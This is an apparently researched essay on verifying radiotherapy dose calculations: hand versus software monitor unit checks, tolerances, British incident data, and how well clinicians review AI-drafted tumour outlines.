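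At Edinburgh, however, the interviews supported the same conclusion as the records. The radiographers knew the steps for running RadCalc but had a limited understanding of what it calculated, so the entry of 200% meant little to them. The physicist, whom colleagues went to for advice on the program, had far more experience, having completed 15 practice calculations and ten supervised ones by 2012. This experience did not help enough once the procedure had changed.

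### Two people using one method

The more likely the two radiographers were to make the same mistake, the less protection the second calculation gave. Suppose, for illustration, that a radiographer forgets to double the percentage in one of every 20 such calculations. If two radiographers make this mistake independently, both will make it in one of every 400 treatments. Edinburgh planned about 13 of these treatments a year, so this would happen about once in 30 years. If the second radiographer makes the mistake half the time when the first has made it, the rate rises to one in 40 treatments, or about once in three years.

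The investigators' first recommendation was to use a different method for the second calculation, which would have broken this link even if no one had become better at arithmetic.

They also suggested that where staff seldom do a type of calculation, the centre might keep the skill in use by requiring each person to record at least three real or practice examples a year. Neither radiographer would have met that standard with real patients alone, since even the highest estimate, eight plans in four years, is only two a year.

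Lack of practice can explain only the initial error. Staff missed it in the second calculation because they used the same method as in the first, and in the third because they understood RadCalc poorly.

### What training and certification still require

New staff still learn hand calculation. In Britain, the National School of Healthcare Science's *Competency information* for trainee medical physicists includes manual calculation from charts, correcting for field size, wedges, points away from the middle of the beam and changes in source-to-skin distance. Staff made largely the same corrections before planning computers. Trainees must also carry out independent monitor unit calculations and, under another of the school's competencies, understand why departments need these calculations and the limitations of different computer methods.

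The School's *Training activity information* asks trainees to do manual calculations repeatedly and compare them with the planning system's results. It prompts them to think beforehand about what they would do if the two differed significantly. When the results do differ, it suggests rechecking the manual calculation as well as the computer's settings, which the Edinburgh staff failed to do.

These requirements apply to physicists. Radiographers made the original mistake at Edinburgh, and they do most of the first calculations for kilovoltage treatment in Britain, so training physicists does not protect every patient.

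In the United States, the American Registry of Radiologic Technologists (ARRT) certifies radiation therapists, as radiographers are called there. Its exam will still have a section called "Prescription and Dose Calculation" after the next revision takes effect in February 2027, according to ARRT's *Updated Radiation Therapy Documents* (2026). How much of the section concerns hand calculation is not clear from its title. Until then, the section also covers combining a patient's planning scan with other diagnostic images, which is a different skill.

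ARRT's radiation therapy exam is unlikely to preserve hand calculation if therapists stop using it at work. According to ARRT's *Examination Content Specifications*, the exam includes a topic only if it relates directly to tasks on ARRT's inventory of what therapists do. ARRT bases this inventory on surveys of practising staff, and it surveyed 2,000 of them for the 2027 revision (ARRT, 2025). The *Content Specifications for the Examination in Radiation Therapy* (ARRT, 2010) also based the exam on what new therapists typically need at work. This is a reasonable way to design an exam for beginners, but a skill that staff need only when the software fails may hardly show up in a survey of daily work.

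Trainees may also see fewer of the simple treatments that suit hand calculation. In its changes for 2022, ARRT removed single-beam spine treatment from the list of required treatment procedures and custom shielding blocks from the list of accessories (*Updated Radiation Therapy Documents 2022*, 2021). But it also removed IMRT and arc therapy from the treatment list, so it was not simply replacing old techniques with new ones. These lists are at best indirect evidence, because they concern treating patients, not calculating doses.

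Some courses have kept hand and computer calculations separate. In 2015, the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse gave its student dosimetrists a case log with separate entries for calculating whole-nervous-system treatments by hand and by computer, so students could not complete both by learning only the software.

### Has anyone measured a decline?

No study appears to have tested whether radiotherapy staff have become worse at monitor unit calculations over time. There is good evidence that many of them now do fewer, so it is reasonable to infer some loss of fluency.

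The study closest to the subject is *Factors Influencing Radiation Therapists' Perceptions of Performing Manual Monitor Unit Calculations*, by Lam, Tan and colleagues, from a cancer centre in Toronto. They studied how therapists who normally work with computers regard manual calculation, and drew on research about how skills fade without use. These perceptions matter because a therapist who dislikes or fears a calculation will probably avoid it, but they are a poor measure of ability, as the confident radiographers at Edinburgh showed.

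*An Evaluation of Health Numeracy among Radiation Therapists and Dosimetrists* reports a larger American survey that did test performance, but in general medical numeracy, a different skill. Researchers sent the test to 14,228 members of the American Society of Radiologic Technologists in 2017 and analysed the answers of 662 radiation oncology professionals. The median score was 18 out of 20, and about 58% scored in the highest band. Roughly one in six scored no higher than 15, the average for first-year college students.

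These results suggest that most radiotherapy staff are comfortable with numbers and that a minority struggle. They come from a single year, so they cannot show a trend. Fewer than 5% of the members who received the test responded, and people who are unsure of their arithmetic may be less willing to take such a test. General numeracy is also not enough to get right the decision that caused trouble at Edinburgh, since someone can understand percentages and still forget that the centre's method requires doubling one.

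Evidence from actual calculations with look-up tables is more reassuring. *FMEA occurrence values for four failure modes occurring using look‐up tables* reports frequent small slips by dosimetrists and physicists, none of which changed the monitor units by 1.7% or more. But these staff do such calculations as part of their job, so they are not the ones most likely to have lost the skill.

Surveys of practice help to date the change, but they don't measure staff's ability to calculate by hand. Radformation (2021), which sells radiotherapy software, cites a 2013 survey in which 86.5% of respondents used independent hand calculations to set the monitor units for electron beams, which treat tumours near the surface. The other 13.5% used the planning system's result. The company has a commercial interest in portraying hand calculation as obsolete, so the figure needs some caution, but it suggests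 that manual work lasted longer for some treatments than for others.

It would be difficult to test now whether the skill has declined, because nobody gave staff a standard test in the 1970s or 1980s. Comparing older staff with younger ones would not solve the problem, because the older group learned at a different time and has more experience overall, and some of those who found calculation hard may have left the profession. A younger therapist who was never taught a particular calculation has a gap in training rather than a lost skill, and that needs a different remedy.

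A better study would follow the same people over time. Researchers could train new radiographers to a set standard, then randomly assign half of them to do the three practice calculations a year that the Edinburgh investigators suggested, and the other half to do none. Testing everyone again after two or three years would show how quickly the skill fades and whether three calculations a year are enough to keep it.

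The test would need to include uncommon treatments, because a radiographer might calculate single beams correctly but fail on opposed ones. It should also include finished calculations with hidden errors, and cases where a program and a hand calculation disagree and either could be wrong. Some suitable formats exist. Roumeliotis, Warkentin and colleagues (2026), in *Competency-based simulation and evaluation in medical education*, developed a simulation programme for evaluating trainee physicists. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of test questions for AI language models, includes monitor unit calculations to complete and a colleague's calculations to check. Researchers could give similar questions to staff.

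Such a study would have to be fairly large, because serious errors are uncommon. Suppose practised staff make a serious error in 5% of test calculations and unpractised staff in 10%. By the usual sample-size formula, researchers would need about 430 calculations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need more if each person did several calculations, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. Few departments have enough staff to do this alone.

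### Should departments keep teaching it?

Supporters of teaching hand calculation argue that it gives staff a sense of which numbers are plausible. The Edinburgh investigators agreed that experienced treatment radiographers usually know roughly how many monitor units to expect in manually calculated treatments, even rare ones. Yet the radiographers who ran the machine did not notice that the settings were twice what they should have been. They told the investigators that they had probably been concentrating on the daily images and on positioning the patient, whose condition made this difficult. The error may also have been harder to notice because 493 resembled an ordinary single-beam setting.

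With IMRT, a sense of how many monitor units a plan should need can mislead. McNair, Francis and Balyckyi (2004) noted in *Clinical implementation of dynamic intensity-modulated radiotherapy* that treatment with moving leaves needs more monitor units than conventional treatment, so someone who learned what to expect from plain beams would find the monitor units in many correct plans suspiciously high.

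A written list of expected ranges does not depend on anyone's memory. The Edinburgh investigators suggested that the centre might also compare each patient's monitor units with stored values electronically, ideally just before the first fraction. A comparison at that point would catch an error from any earlier stage, even if the radiographers were busy with something else. The range would have to be specific to the technique, because one that covered all neck treatments would probably have included 493.

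A stronger argument for hand calculation is that it teaches people to interpret a disagreement with the computer. In *Response to “Comment on ‘Independent corroboration of monitor unit calculations’”*, Leszczynski and Dunscombe (2001) answered the objection that manual checks are less accurate than a three-dimensional planning system. They argued that a manual check can still be useful if its results are consistent and staff understand why they differ from the computer's. If the hand figure is normally 2% below the computer's for a certain treatment, that difference is no cause for concern, while exact agreement might be. Someone who has never worked through the factors will find it harder to know which differences to expect.

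Others would spend the time on newer technology. ASRT argued in a white paper on safety that more complex equipment benefits patients only if the staff who plan and deliver treatment keep their skills up to date. Some newer training tools don't cover monitor units at all. *Virtual Dosimetrists (2025)* describes a simulator that produces dose maps of varying quality in about seven seconds. Trainees can use these to practise recognising and improving poor plans, which a hand calculation at one point does very little to teach.

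Edinburgh also supports this side, since the software's answer was right and knowing the software better would have protected the patient. But the staff lacked largely the same knowledge in both cases. They had to remember that each beam supplies half the dose, both to see why 400 cGy was the wrong entry in RadCalc and to use the depth-dose table correctly. A few hand calculations are a quick way to teach this, because the trainee has to deal with every factor that the program handles out of sight.

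This supports teaching the method and refreshing it occasionally, rather than drilling routine sums at length. The most useful exercises would probably have trainees work on rare treatments both by hand and with the program, with an error planted sometimes in the program's inputs and sometimes in the hand calculation. If the error were always in one of them, trainees would learn to trust the other, as the Edinburgh radiographers had learned to trust their own arithmetic.

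## What replaced the hand calculation, and how well does it catch errors?

In most departments another computer program now does the second calculation. The AAPM, the American medical physicists' association, has published two reports on this kind of check. One, *Verification of monitor unit calculations for non-IMRT clinical radiotherapy* (2011), by Stern, Heaton and colleagues, covers treatments simple enough for the traditional formula. They recall that when people worked from look-up tables, the need for a second calculation was obvious, and a second person repeated the work.

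For IMRT and arc therapy, the *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* recommends how departments should test a checking program before using it and periodically afterwards, and how large a disagreement should prompt action. It also reviews commercial programs. The *Erratum to Report of AAPM Task Group 219* later disclosed that two of the report's authors came from commercial companies.

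### How secondary calculation software works

Programs differ in detail, but a typical check has five steps:

1. The planner exports the finished plan. The file gives each beam's energy, direction and monitor units, and the position of every leaf in the multileaf collimator as the beam runs. Some programs also import the CT scan and the outlines of the tumour and organs.
2. The program looks up the treatment machine in its own library, where physicists have stored the machine's output, depth doses, scatter factors and other beam data.
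3. It calculates the dose that the plan's monitor units would deliver.
4. It compares this dose with the planning system's, as a percentage difference at one point or, in the more elaborate programs, at thousands of points throughout the body.
5. If the difference exceeds the department's tolerance, the program flags the plan and a member of staff has to find the reason.

There are two main ways to do the third step. According to Radformation's *What is a Medical Physicist?*, the 2021 AAPM report sorts programs into factor-based and model-based ones. (Radformation sells a checking program, and its article complains that the report left it out.)

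A factor-based program does the same calculation a person did with the tables, but faster. For an IMRT beam, it applies the factors to each small part of the treatment and adds up the results. Suppose a beam runs for 200 monitor units, and a point in the tumour is behind a leaf for 150 of them. If the open beam gives the point 0.8 cGy per monitor unit and a closed leaf lets 1.5% of the radiation through, the point receives 50 × 0.8 = 40 cGy directly and 150 × 0.8 × 0.015 = 1.8 cGy through the leaf. A real program would also adjust for scatter, and a plan can have hundreds of parts.

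A model-based program uses the patient's scan to simulate how radiation travels through the body, as the planning system does. It should agree with the planning system more closely in places such as the lung, where the old formula is inaccurate. But the more a checking program resembles the program it checks, the more likely the two are to make the same mistake.

### How much do two correct calculations differ?

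A tolerance has to be wide enough for correct plans to pass, so departments need to know how much two sound calculations normally differ. Two Canadian centres measured this before IMRT became common.

Leszczynski and Dunscombe (2000), in *Independent corroboration of monitor unit calculations*, checked 497 plans at a centre in Sudbury, Ontario. They measured the depth of each treatment point with a ruler, on the scan or outline used for planning. They took the other factors from tables and typed everything into a spreadsheet, which calculated the dose that the planning system's monitor units would deliver. The tables were based on separate measurements and were several years older than the planning system's data.

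Chan and colleagues compared monitor units instead of doses, for more than 13,500 beams planned between May 1998 and December 2001. Their results can go in the same table as dose comparisons because, if the planning system sets 1% more monitor units than the hand method would, the hand method predicts a dose 1% higher than the planning system does.

| Treatment site | Sudbury: number of plans | Mean difference (standard deviation) | Chan and colleagues: number of beams | Mean difference (standard deviation) |
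|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 110 | +0.2% (0.8) | 3,577 | +1.0% (0.5) |
| Rectum | 59 | −1.0% (0.9) | 1,948 | +1.1% (0.8) |
| Brain | 23 | +0.7% (0.6) | 741 | +1.3% (0.8) |
| Breast | 117 | +0.1% (0.9) | 7,510 | +1.2% (1.6) |

Across all 497 Sudbury plans, which also included sites such as the lung and the head and neck, the mean difference was 0.2% and the standard deviation 1.2%. Chan and colleagues' most extreme results, −4.6% and +7.7%, were both for breast beams.

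Neither team reported finding a mistake in a planning system or in a patient's plan. Their results therefore show how well the two methods agree when nothing is wrong, but not how many errors the comparison would catch.

Most of the differences had simple explanations. The hand method assumed a flat surface, while a breast or a skull curves away from the beam. For 17 patients treated above the collarbone, Chan and colleagues simplified the plans by removing features such as wedges, sloping skin and shielding one at a time. The average difference fell from about 2.8% to 1.1%. Prostate beams sometimes differed by more than 2% because the hand method ignored small shielding blocks. When the team included the blocks for 100 of these beams, every difference was below 2%, and the centre began making this correction more often.

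### Choosing a tolerance

The same tolerance can be too strict for one treatment and too loose for another. If Chan and colleagues' centre had used Edinburgh's 2.5% tolerance for every beam, and the differences followed a normal distribution, about one breast beam in five would have set off a false alarm, compared with roughly one prostate beam in 700. For beams aimed above the collarbone in one breast technique, where the mean difference was 3.2%, most correct plans would have failed.

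False alarms take time to investigate and make staff more distrustful of warnings. That kind of distrust led staff to overrule a correct warning in the Edinburgh accident that the Scottish Government investigated.

A tolerance centred on zero also catches errors in one direction more readily than in the other. If correct prostate plans usually come out 1% high, a plan with 3% too few monitor units will show a difference of −2% and pass, while one with 3% too many will show +4% and fail. Leszczynski and Dunscombe suggested subtracting the usual difference for each site, which would solve this problem. Chan and colleagues proposed setting a separate threshold for each site, with wider limits for more complicated treatments.

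Widening the limits lets larger errors through. The Pinnacle fault of up to 5% could be hard to tell from the ordinary scatter in breast plans, though a doubled dose would exceed any of these tolerances.

### Can a less accurate method check a more accurate one?

The Sudbury results started an argument about how good a check has to be. In *Comment on “Independent corroboration of monitor unit calculations”*, Mihailidis (2001) argued that an independent calculation should include every significant factor, and objected that the spreadsheet left some out. The dose a few centimetres from an open beam's central axis can be 2.5 to 4% higher than on the axis, and a thick wedge changes the beam's penetration enough to alter the dose at depth by up to 2%.

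In the reply mentioned earlier, Leszczynski and Dunscombe defended checks that have a consistent, well-understood bias. They pointed out that the large corrections apply to single beams at unusual points, while their own comparison used the total dose from several beams at a point near the middle. If four beams contribute equally and one is wrong by 2%, the total is wrong by only 0.5%.

Their argument is convincing for the errors they had in mind. They expected most serious mistakes in individual plans to come from people misusing the planning system, misinterpreting its output or transferring figures wrongly. The North Staffordshire staff misinterpreted the output, and most of the resulting errors were far larger than the 1.2% scatter in the Sudbury data.

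Mihailidis has the stronger argument about treatments above the collarbone, where Leszczynski and Dunscombe themselves attributed their average difference of 1.3% to a missing off-axis factor. The objection also matters more if a department wants to find small faults in the planning system itself, because a physicist cannot use a method that may be wrong by 2% to find a 2% fault.

### Mistakes in reading the tables

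People make mistakes when they copy numbers, which is one reason to replace manual look-up with software. *FMEA occurrence values for four failure modes occurring using look‐up tables* measured how often this happened at the University of Utah. The team was testing a new form that would automatically calculate monitor units for total body irradiation, in which the beam covers the whole patient. They compared its results with old calculations and found errors that nobody had noticed.

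They then repeated 109 calculations for 62 patients from five years of treatment: 47 original calculations by dosimetrists and 62 second checks by physicists.

| Type of discrepancy | Share of calculations affected |
|---|---|
| Rounding, or using a table value without interpolating | 53.1% |
| Typing error | 10.4% |
| Value from the wrong row or column | 6.3% |
| Step skipped or wrongly copied | 4.2% |

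(These percentages correspond exactly to 51, 10, 6 and 4 calculations out of 96, not 109, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Much of the rounding was probably deliberate, to save time, and one physicist did a large part of it. The other slips were real mistakes that the second check left uncorrected. Because none of them changed the monitor units much, the dosimetrist's and physicist's totals agreed closely enough for both to accept them.

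The second check missed errors small enough to fall within its tolerance. It probably caught larger ones, but the records don't show how many because staff replaced faulty calculations before filing the plan. The published rates are therefore likely to be too low.

The typing errors that remained suggest that staff made such corrections. If someone typing a factor of 0.826 enters 9 as the last digit, the answer changes by less than half a per cent, but entering 5 as the first digit raises the monitor units by 57%. Typing errors should affect the first digit of a number as well as the last, yet every one that remained was nearly harmless. Staff either noticed the implausible numbers themselves or found the errors by comparing the two totals.

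The physicists made typing and look-up errors about as often as the dosimetrists. The team took this as evidence that the physicists had not become careless after seeing that their answers were close to the dosimetrists'. The team recommended automatic forms to eliminate the look-up.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

Records of real treatments seldom show the serious errors that a check caught. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the checkers miss.

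In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness* (2018), Gopan, Smith and colleagues used this method to study the physicist's review of a plan before treatment. The physicist checks much more than monitor units in this review, and may compare the plan with the prescription, look at the dose map and confirm that the right scan was used.

In many departments, doctors meet each week to review one another's plans. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted plans with simulated errors into these meetings at random. The doctors detected 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems.

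That is a low rate for people whose task was to find problems, but it doesn't measure how well anyone checks monitor units. Doctors at such meetings are better placed to judge whether the right area will receive the right dose than to recalculate how long a beam should run. A checking program can detect a wrong number of monitor units, but not that the doctor has outlined the wrong lymph nodes.

Combining the two kinds of check protects against more kinds of error, but their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied to find how many errors would pass both. Suppose a program misses 30% of errors and a human reviewer misses 45%. If both look for the same errors and fail independently, 13.5% get through. If the program cannot detect a certain kind of error, 45% of those errors get through. And if the reviewer looks less carefully at plans the program has passed, more errors will get through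 than the multiplication suggests.

Because serious errors are rare, reviewers also find it hard to stay in practice. A physicist may check several plans before finding a significant problem, according to the AAPM's report on simulated error training (AAPM, 2024). The AAPM recommends practising on plans with planted errors, so that physicists learn to recognise hazardous mistakes before they meet a real one.

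### Recalculation or measurement?

Hospitals that use IMRT often test each plan by measurement before treating the patient. A physicist delivers the patient's beams to a block containing detectors and compares the readings with the dose that the planning system predicts for the block. Measurement seems a stronger test than any calculation because it uses the real machine.

*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement‐based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, Glenn and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals' own measurements and independent recalculation against an outside standard. IROC Houston, the American auditing body, has hospitals plan and treat a model of a head and neck as they would a patient, and measures the dose with detectors inside the model. The comparison covered 337 of these tests, 18 of which had failed. The researchers checked whether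 each hospital's measurements had predicted the result, and recalculated each plan with a separate program.

The recalculation flagged 72% of the failures and the hospitals' measurements flagged 6%, according to figures Kry presented under the same title at a conference in 2018. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 1 of the 18 failures. With so few failures, the uncertainty is large, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They run from about 47 to 90% for recalculation and from almost zero to 27% for measurement.

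A method can catch more failures simply by flagging more plans, so the researchers also compared the methods across different pass marks. Given one failed test and one passed test chosen at random, the recalculation gives the failed one the worse score 79% of the time, compared with 60% for the hospitals' measurements and 50% for guessing. Kry and colleagues acknowledged that neither method was good at detecting modest errors, where the dose to the model was poor but still passed.

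Measurement may have done badly partly because hospitals take the readings in a uniform block. To predict those readings, the planning system has to calculate the dose again for the block. A fault that affected only the calculation for the patient, for example in how the program handled bone or air, may not recur in this second calculation.

Whether a second calculation would catch a failure depends on the cause. Stingo, Followill and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment planning system calculation errors are present in most*, had built a recalculation system to help hospitals that failed IROC's test, because the test did not identify what had gone wrong. As the title indicates, calculation errors by planning systems were common among the failures. A second calculation is well suited to finding such errors, but it would catch few failures caused by sticking leaves or drifting machine output,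 which measurement is better at detecting.

Companies that sell measuring equipment have disputed the broader conclusions people draw from this work. Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021) lists as a misconception the claim that calculation is more sensitive than measurement, and gives the title of the 2019 paper as an example. The company has an obvious interest, but it is right that the result doesn't justify giving up measurement. Rangaraj, Boddu and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness*, started from the common view that no single method detects every error. On 16 IMRT plans, they compared measurement with a combination of independent calculation and the treatment machine's log files, which record what the machine did.

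Hospitals also have reason not to expect a 72% detection rate from their own checking software. The researchers used standard beam data for each class of accelerator, not data from the hospital they were testing, and few checks inside a hospital are that independent.

### Errors that reach both calculations

A second program detects an error only if the error affects the two calculations differently. Importing the plan electronically saves time and prevents typing errors, but it also gives both programs the same input. Leszczynski and Dunscombe measured depths with a ruler, so they would have noticed if the planning system had put the skin in the wrong place. A program that imports the skin outline with the plan will calculate the same wrong depth as the planning system.

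An error in the beam data can affect both results in the same way. Gershkevitsh, Pesznyak and colleagues, in *Dosimetric inter-institutional comparison in European radiotherapy centres*, report how often such data were wrong. Between 2007 and 2012, auditors supported by the IAEA took a model of a human chest to 60 centres in eight European countries. Each centre planned eight test treatments, and the auditors measured the doses delivered to the model. They collected 190 sets of results, one for each combination of beam and calculation method.

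About 10% of the sets revealed problems that needed correction. Half of these problems came from the data in the planning system or from the way physicists had fitted its model of the beam. Another 39% came from the calibration of the machine, and 11% were mechanical. (These shares would fit 9, 7 and 2 problems out of 18.)

A second program with its own beam data might have caught the first half of the errors, but one that used a copy of the planning system's data would have repeated many of them. The rest were machine faults, which only a measurement can find.

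Buying the same software doesn't guarantee the same accuracy. The auditors compared 12 centres that used the same planning system and calculation method with similar accelerators. After they removed the effect of calibration, up to 39% of the measured points at a centre were still outside the agreed limits. The difference in accuracy between centres must have come largely from the data and settings each centre had entered.

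Some of these errors can be found easily by comparing a centre's data with published values for the same model of accelerator. The auditors did this for output and wedge factors, investigated differences above 4%, and found several typing errors. They set the limit at 4% because real machines vary by about 2% (one standard deviation), so smaller typing errors would have gone undetected.

Using the same supplier for both programs could also make them less independent, if the supplier reuses code or beam models. The audit and the Canadian comparisons did not test this, so a department has reason to ask the supplier what the programs share, but not to conclude that such checks fail.

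The effect of each kind of error depends on where it enters:

| Source of the error | Would a second program disagree? |
|---|---|
| Fault in the planning system's calculation | Probably, if the program calculates in a different way |
| Wrong beam data in the planning system | Only if the second program has separate data |
| Wrong calibration of the treatment machine | No |
| Wrong scan, outline or prescription in the exported plan | No, unless someone enters the correct information separately |
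| Change made after the plan was exported | No, unless staff check the figures actually set on the machine |

The last row includes Glasgow and, if staff made the second correction by hand, North Staffordshire. A program that checked only the exported plan would have approved those plans. Electronic transfer to the treatment machine has removed many of the manual steps that led to such accidents. Where manual steps remain, a department needs to check the number that reaches the machine.

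### Calculation errors in British incident reports

UKHSA's *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report* for 2022 and 2023 analysed 22,113 reports of errors and near misses from Britain's voluntary reporting system. In 97.5% of them, the error had little or no effect on the patient.

The report does not give a separate figure for wrong dose calculations, and none of the ten most frequent kinds of error is specifically a calculation error. Planning as a whole accounted for 3,193 reports (14.4%), or about 8 for every 1,000 of the estimated 405,585 prescriptions over the two years. These reports include errors in outlining tumours and in producing plans, so the rate of reported calculation errors must be lower.

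The national figures include only the errors that hospitals report. Individual hospital organisations submitted between 7 and 1,390 reports. In a survey that UKHSA cites, only 20 of 46 respondents said they reported errors of every severity. A calculation error that software catches before treatment is a near miss, which hospitals are less likely to report than a serious overdose. The national figures may therefore omit many of the cases in which a second calculation caught an error.

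Staff most often found errors by reviewing images taken at the treatment machine, which accounted for 14.6% of the reports that recorded how the error was found. These images show whether the patient is in the right position, but not whether the beam will run for twice as long as it should. Staff have to catch a wrong monitor unit setting by other means, preferably before the patient arrives.

Checks at the end of each stage of the process made up 30% of the safety barriers recorded as having failed to stop an error. Most of these checks are manual, and UKHSA comments that people make mistakes and that such checks are less effective than other preventive measures. The 30% doesn't measure how often the checks fail, and it will be high partly because hospitals carry out so many of them.

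Automation may have reduced some errors. UKHSA's *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report* for 2020 and 2021 found that data-entry errors had become a smaller share of reports over five years, and suggested that hospitals were copying fewer figures by hand. The latest edition of *Safer radiotherapy* shows that the share of equipment and IT failures rose from 10.3% in 2021 to 17.0% in 2025. Many of these failures involve imaging equipment and lead to a repeat scan, so the increase is not evidence that planning systems are calculating doses less reliably.

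Counting reports also gives a rare but severe error the same weight as a missed appointment. *Safer RT unseen pathway*, a British review of errors in the background processes that support treatment, describes the Glasgow overdose as a calculation error. In today's national reporting system, that overdose would be one of roughly 11,000 reports a year.

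## What does this history imply for checking plans made by AI?

A dose calculation depends on a plan, which is based on an outline of the tumour. If the outline is in the wrong place, the planning system and the checking program can calculate matching doses for a plan that treats the wrong tissue. Until recently, people drew most of these outlines by hand. AI software now drafts many of them, and staff correct the drafts.

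### What AI does in radiotherapy

Before planning can start, someone has to mark the tumour and the nearby healthy organs on a CT scan. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, a 2026 study of hospital staff who use AI tools, reports that each patient's scan can have up to a hundred slices. Radiographers, dosimetrists and physicists often draw the organs, but the oncologist remains responsible for approving every outline.

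Most current tools use deep learning. A developer trains a neural network on many scans that people have already outlined, and the network then predicts which organ each tiny block of a new scan belongs to. The result resembles a hand-drawn outline, but the program contains no written rule for where the rectum ends, so nobody can check its working as they could with a monitor unit calculation.

A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence-assisted radiotherapy for pelvic and abdominal malignancies*, describes four uses of AI, of which outlining is the most common. In treatment planning, the software typically uses earlier patients' plans to predict what dose each organ should receive, then searches for beam settings that come close. In adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new scan at the treatment machine, and software redraws the outlines and adjusts the plan while the patient waits. AI can also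 help with quality assurance, for example by picking out unusual outlines.

AI is used much more for outlining than for treatment planning. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 American radiotherapy professionals between July and November 2025 for *ROECSG report*. Of the 68 (85%) who used AI, 60 used it for outlining and 16 for treatment planning. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list and a physicists' conference, so the national share using AI is probably well below 85%. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 oncologists and physicists in German-speaking countries, about two-thirds used AI outlining routinely.

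### What the guidance asks of reviewers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, cleared nine outlining products in September 2023 on condition that a health professional reviews the outlines before use. Adaptive radiotherapy systems with American or European clearance also only assist clinicians, who must approve the outlines and plans.

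The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) recommends that reviewers check each structure on every slice and from three directions. Under the guidance, whoever approves an outline is responsible for it. Departments should test the software on at least 20 local cases for each treatment protocol before using it, and retest it at least once a year. The College also says that a department should test a retrained AI model before use, as it would an updated treatment planning system.

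The guidance on skill is firmer than anything hospitals seem to have had when planning computers arrived. It requires everyone who reviews AI outlines to be able to draw them by hand and to maintain that skill. In a highly automated department, this may mean outlining some patients from scratch. Departments must also keep a fully manual route available in case the software fails.

The College warns of anchoring bias as well as automation bias. A reviewer with anchoring bias gives too much weight to the first outline they see. AI outlines tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which makes some errors hard to spot. A reviewer who draws the organ before looking at the software's version might judge that version differently, just as a checker who writes down their own monitor units first is harder to mislead.

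Departments may not follow all of this. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026) covered eight English hospital trusts, six of which used AI. Only two departments reported auditing how they worked after adopting it. Several also had to switch products when one supplier left the market, and at North Staffordshire and Glasgow an old routine became dangerous when the software changed.

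### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The Radiation Planning Assistant is a system for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. In a prototype for prostate and cervical cancer, the user uploads a scan and enters the prescription, the areas to treat and the safety margins. The system draws the outlines and makes the whole plan. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used it to make plans for 20 prostate patients, entering wrong information for five (*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?*). Five physicists from the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston reviewed all 20 plans in their usual way.

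They did fairly well with wrong prescriptions, such as 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy. The paper reports that they caught 80% and never questioned a correct prescription. (Its list of cases has only two wrong prescriptions, one in each half of the test. Four physicists caught the error in the first half and three in the second, which would make 70%.)

Wrong margins were much harder to catch. Planners enlarge the outline of the target by a few millimetres to allow for movement and positioning. The protocol called for 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm in every other direction, but four of the plans used 3 mm all round. Two physicists never commented on margins, so they missed all four. The other three each found all four, but they also questioned 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Only 12 of their 43 warnings about margins were right.

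So many false alarms could be nearly as bad as missing the errors. The physicists had measured margins with an on-screen ruler or recreated them in a different planning system, and two systems can enlarge the same outline slightly differently. The team tried putting the words "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the names of the outlines, and later added a reference outline for comparison, but neither change helped.

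A hand calculation or a checking program would have passed all of these plans, because the monitor units were correct for the margin used, even though that margin was wrong. The plans also met their dose requirements when judged against the area the system had been set to treat. When they were judged against the correct area, the median dose reaching at least 98% of the enlarged prostate target fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, just below the required 57 Gy.

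Users made these mistakes, and the AI did as instructed. The physicists' experience ranged from three months to ten years and made no visible difference, though a group of five could show only a very large effect. Court and colleagues' first remedy is default margins for each hospital, and their second is an alert when someone changes them, both of which would take effect before the plan is made.

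### Starting from the computer's draft

A reviewer may notice that a draft is wrong and still not correct it enough. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, with 13 physicians at a hospital in Essen, Germany. Each physician corrected drafts of the same bladder targets in three sessions, without knowing that a different algorithm had produced the drafts each time. The algorithms transferred an earlier outline to a new scan, and two of them used organ outlines drawn by AI to do so. The team picked 13 stretches of outline where two of the drafts differed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed the true position.

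The quality of the draft affected the final outline, which it would not have done if the physicians had judged only the scan. The draft that started out worse was still worse after correction in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). On average about 70% of the error remained, so a draft 10 mm out of place would end up about 7 mm out. The remaining share ranged from 43% for the physician who corrected most effectively to essentially all of the error for the least effective.

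Experience helped a little. Physicians who had been outlining for at least two years left in a smaller share of the error than those with less experience, by about 12 or 13 percentage points, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

Guberina and colleagues attribute the result to automation bias, but the study can't fully separate bias from poor visibility because no physician drew the targets from scratch. The test stretches were deliberately difficult, and someone who can't see a boundary on a blurred scan has some reason to leave the draft alone. But the physicians usually moved the worse draft further, so they could see that something was wrong. Whatever the reason, a review that removes less than a third of an error is a weak check.

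Two reviewers who start from the same draft also tend to agree with each other. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists, both with over ten years' experience, each outlined 15 patients by hand and later by correcting AI drafts. The Dice score measures agreement as twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, so identical outlines score 1. The oncologists' score for the target rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the AI drafts.

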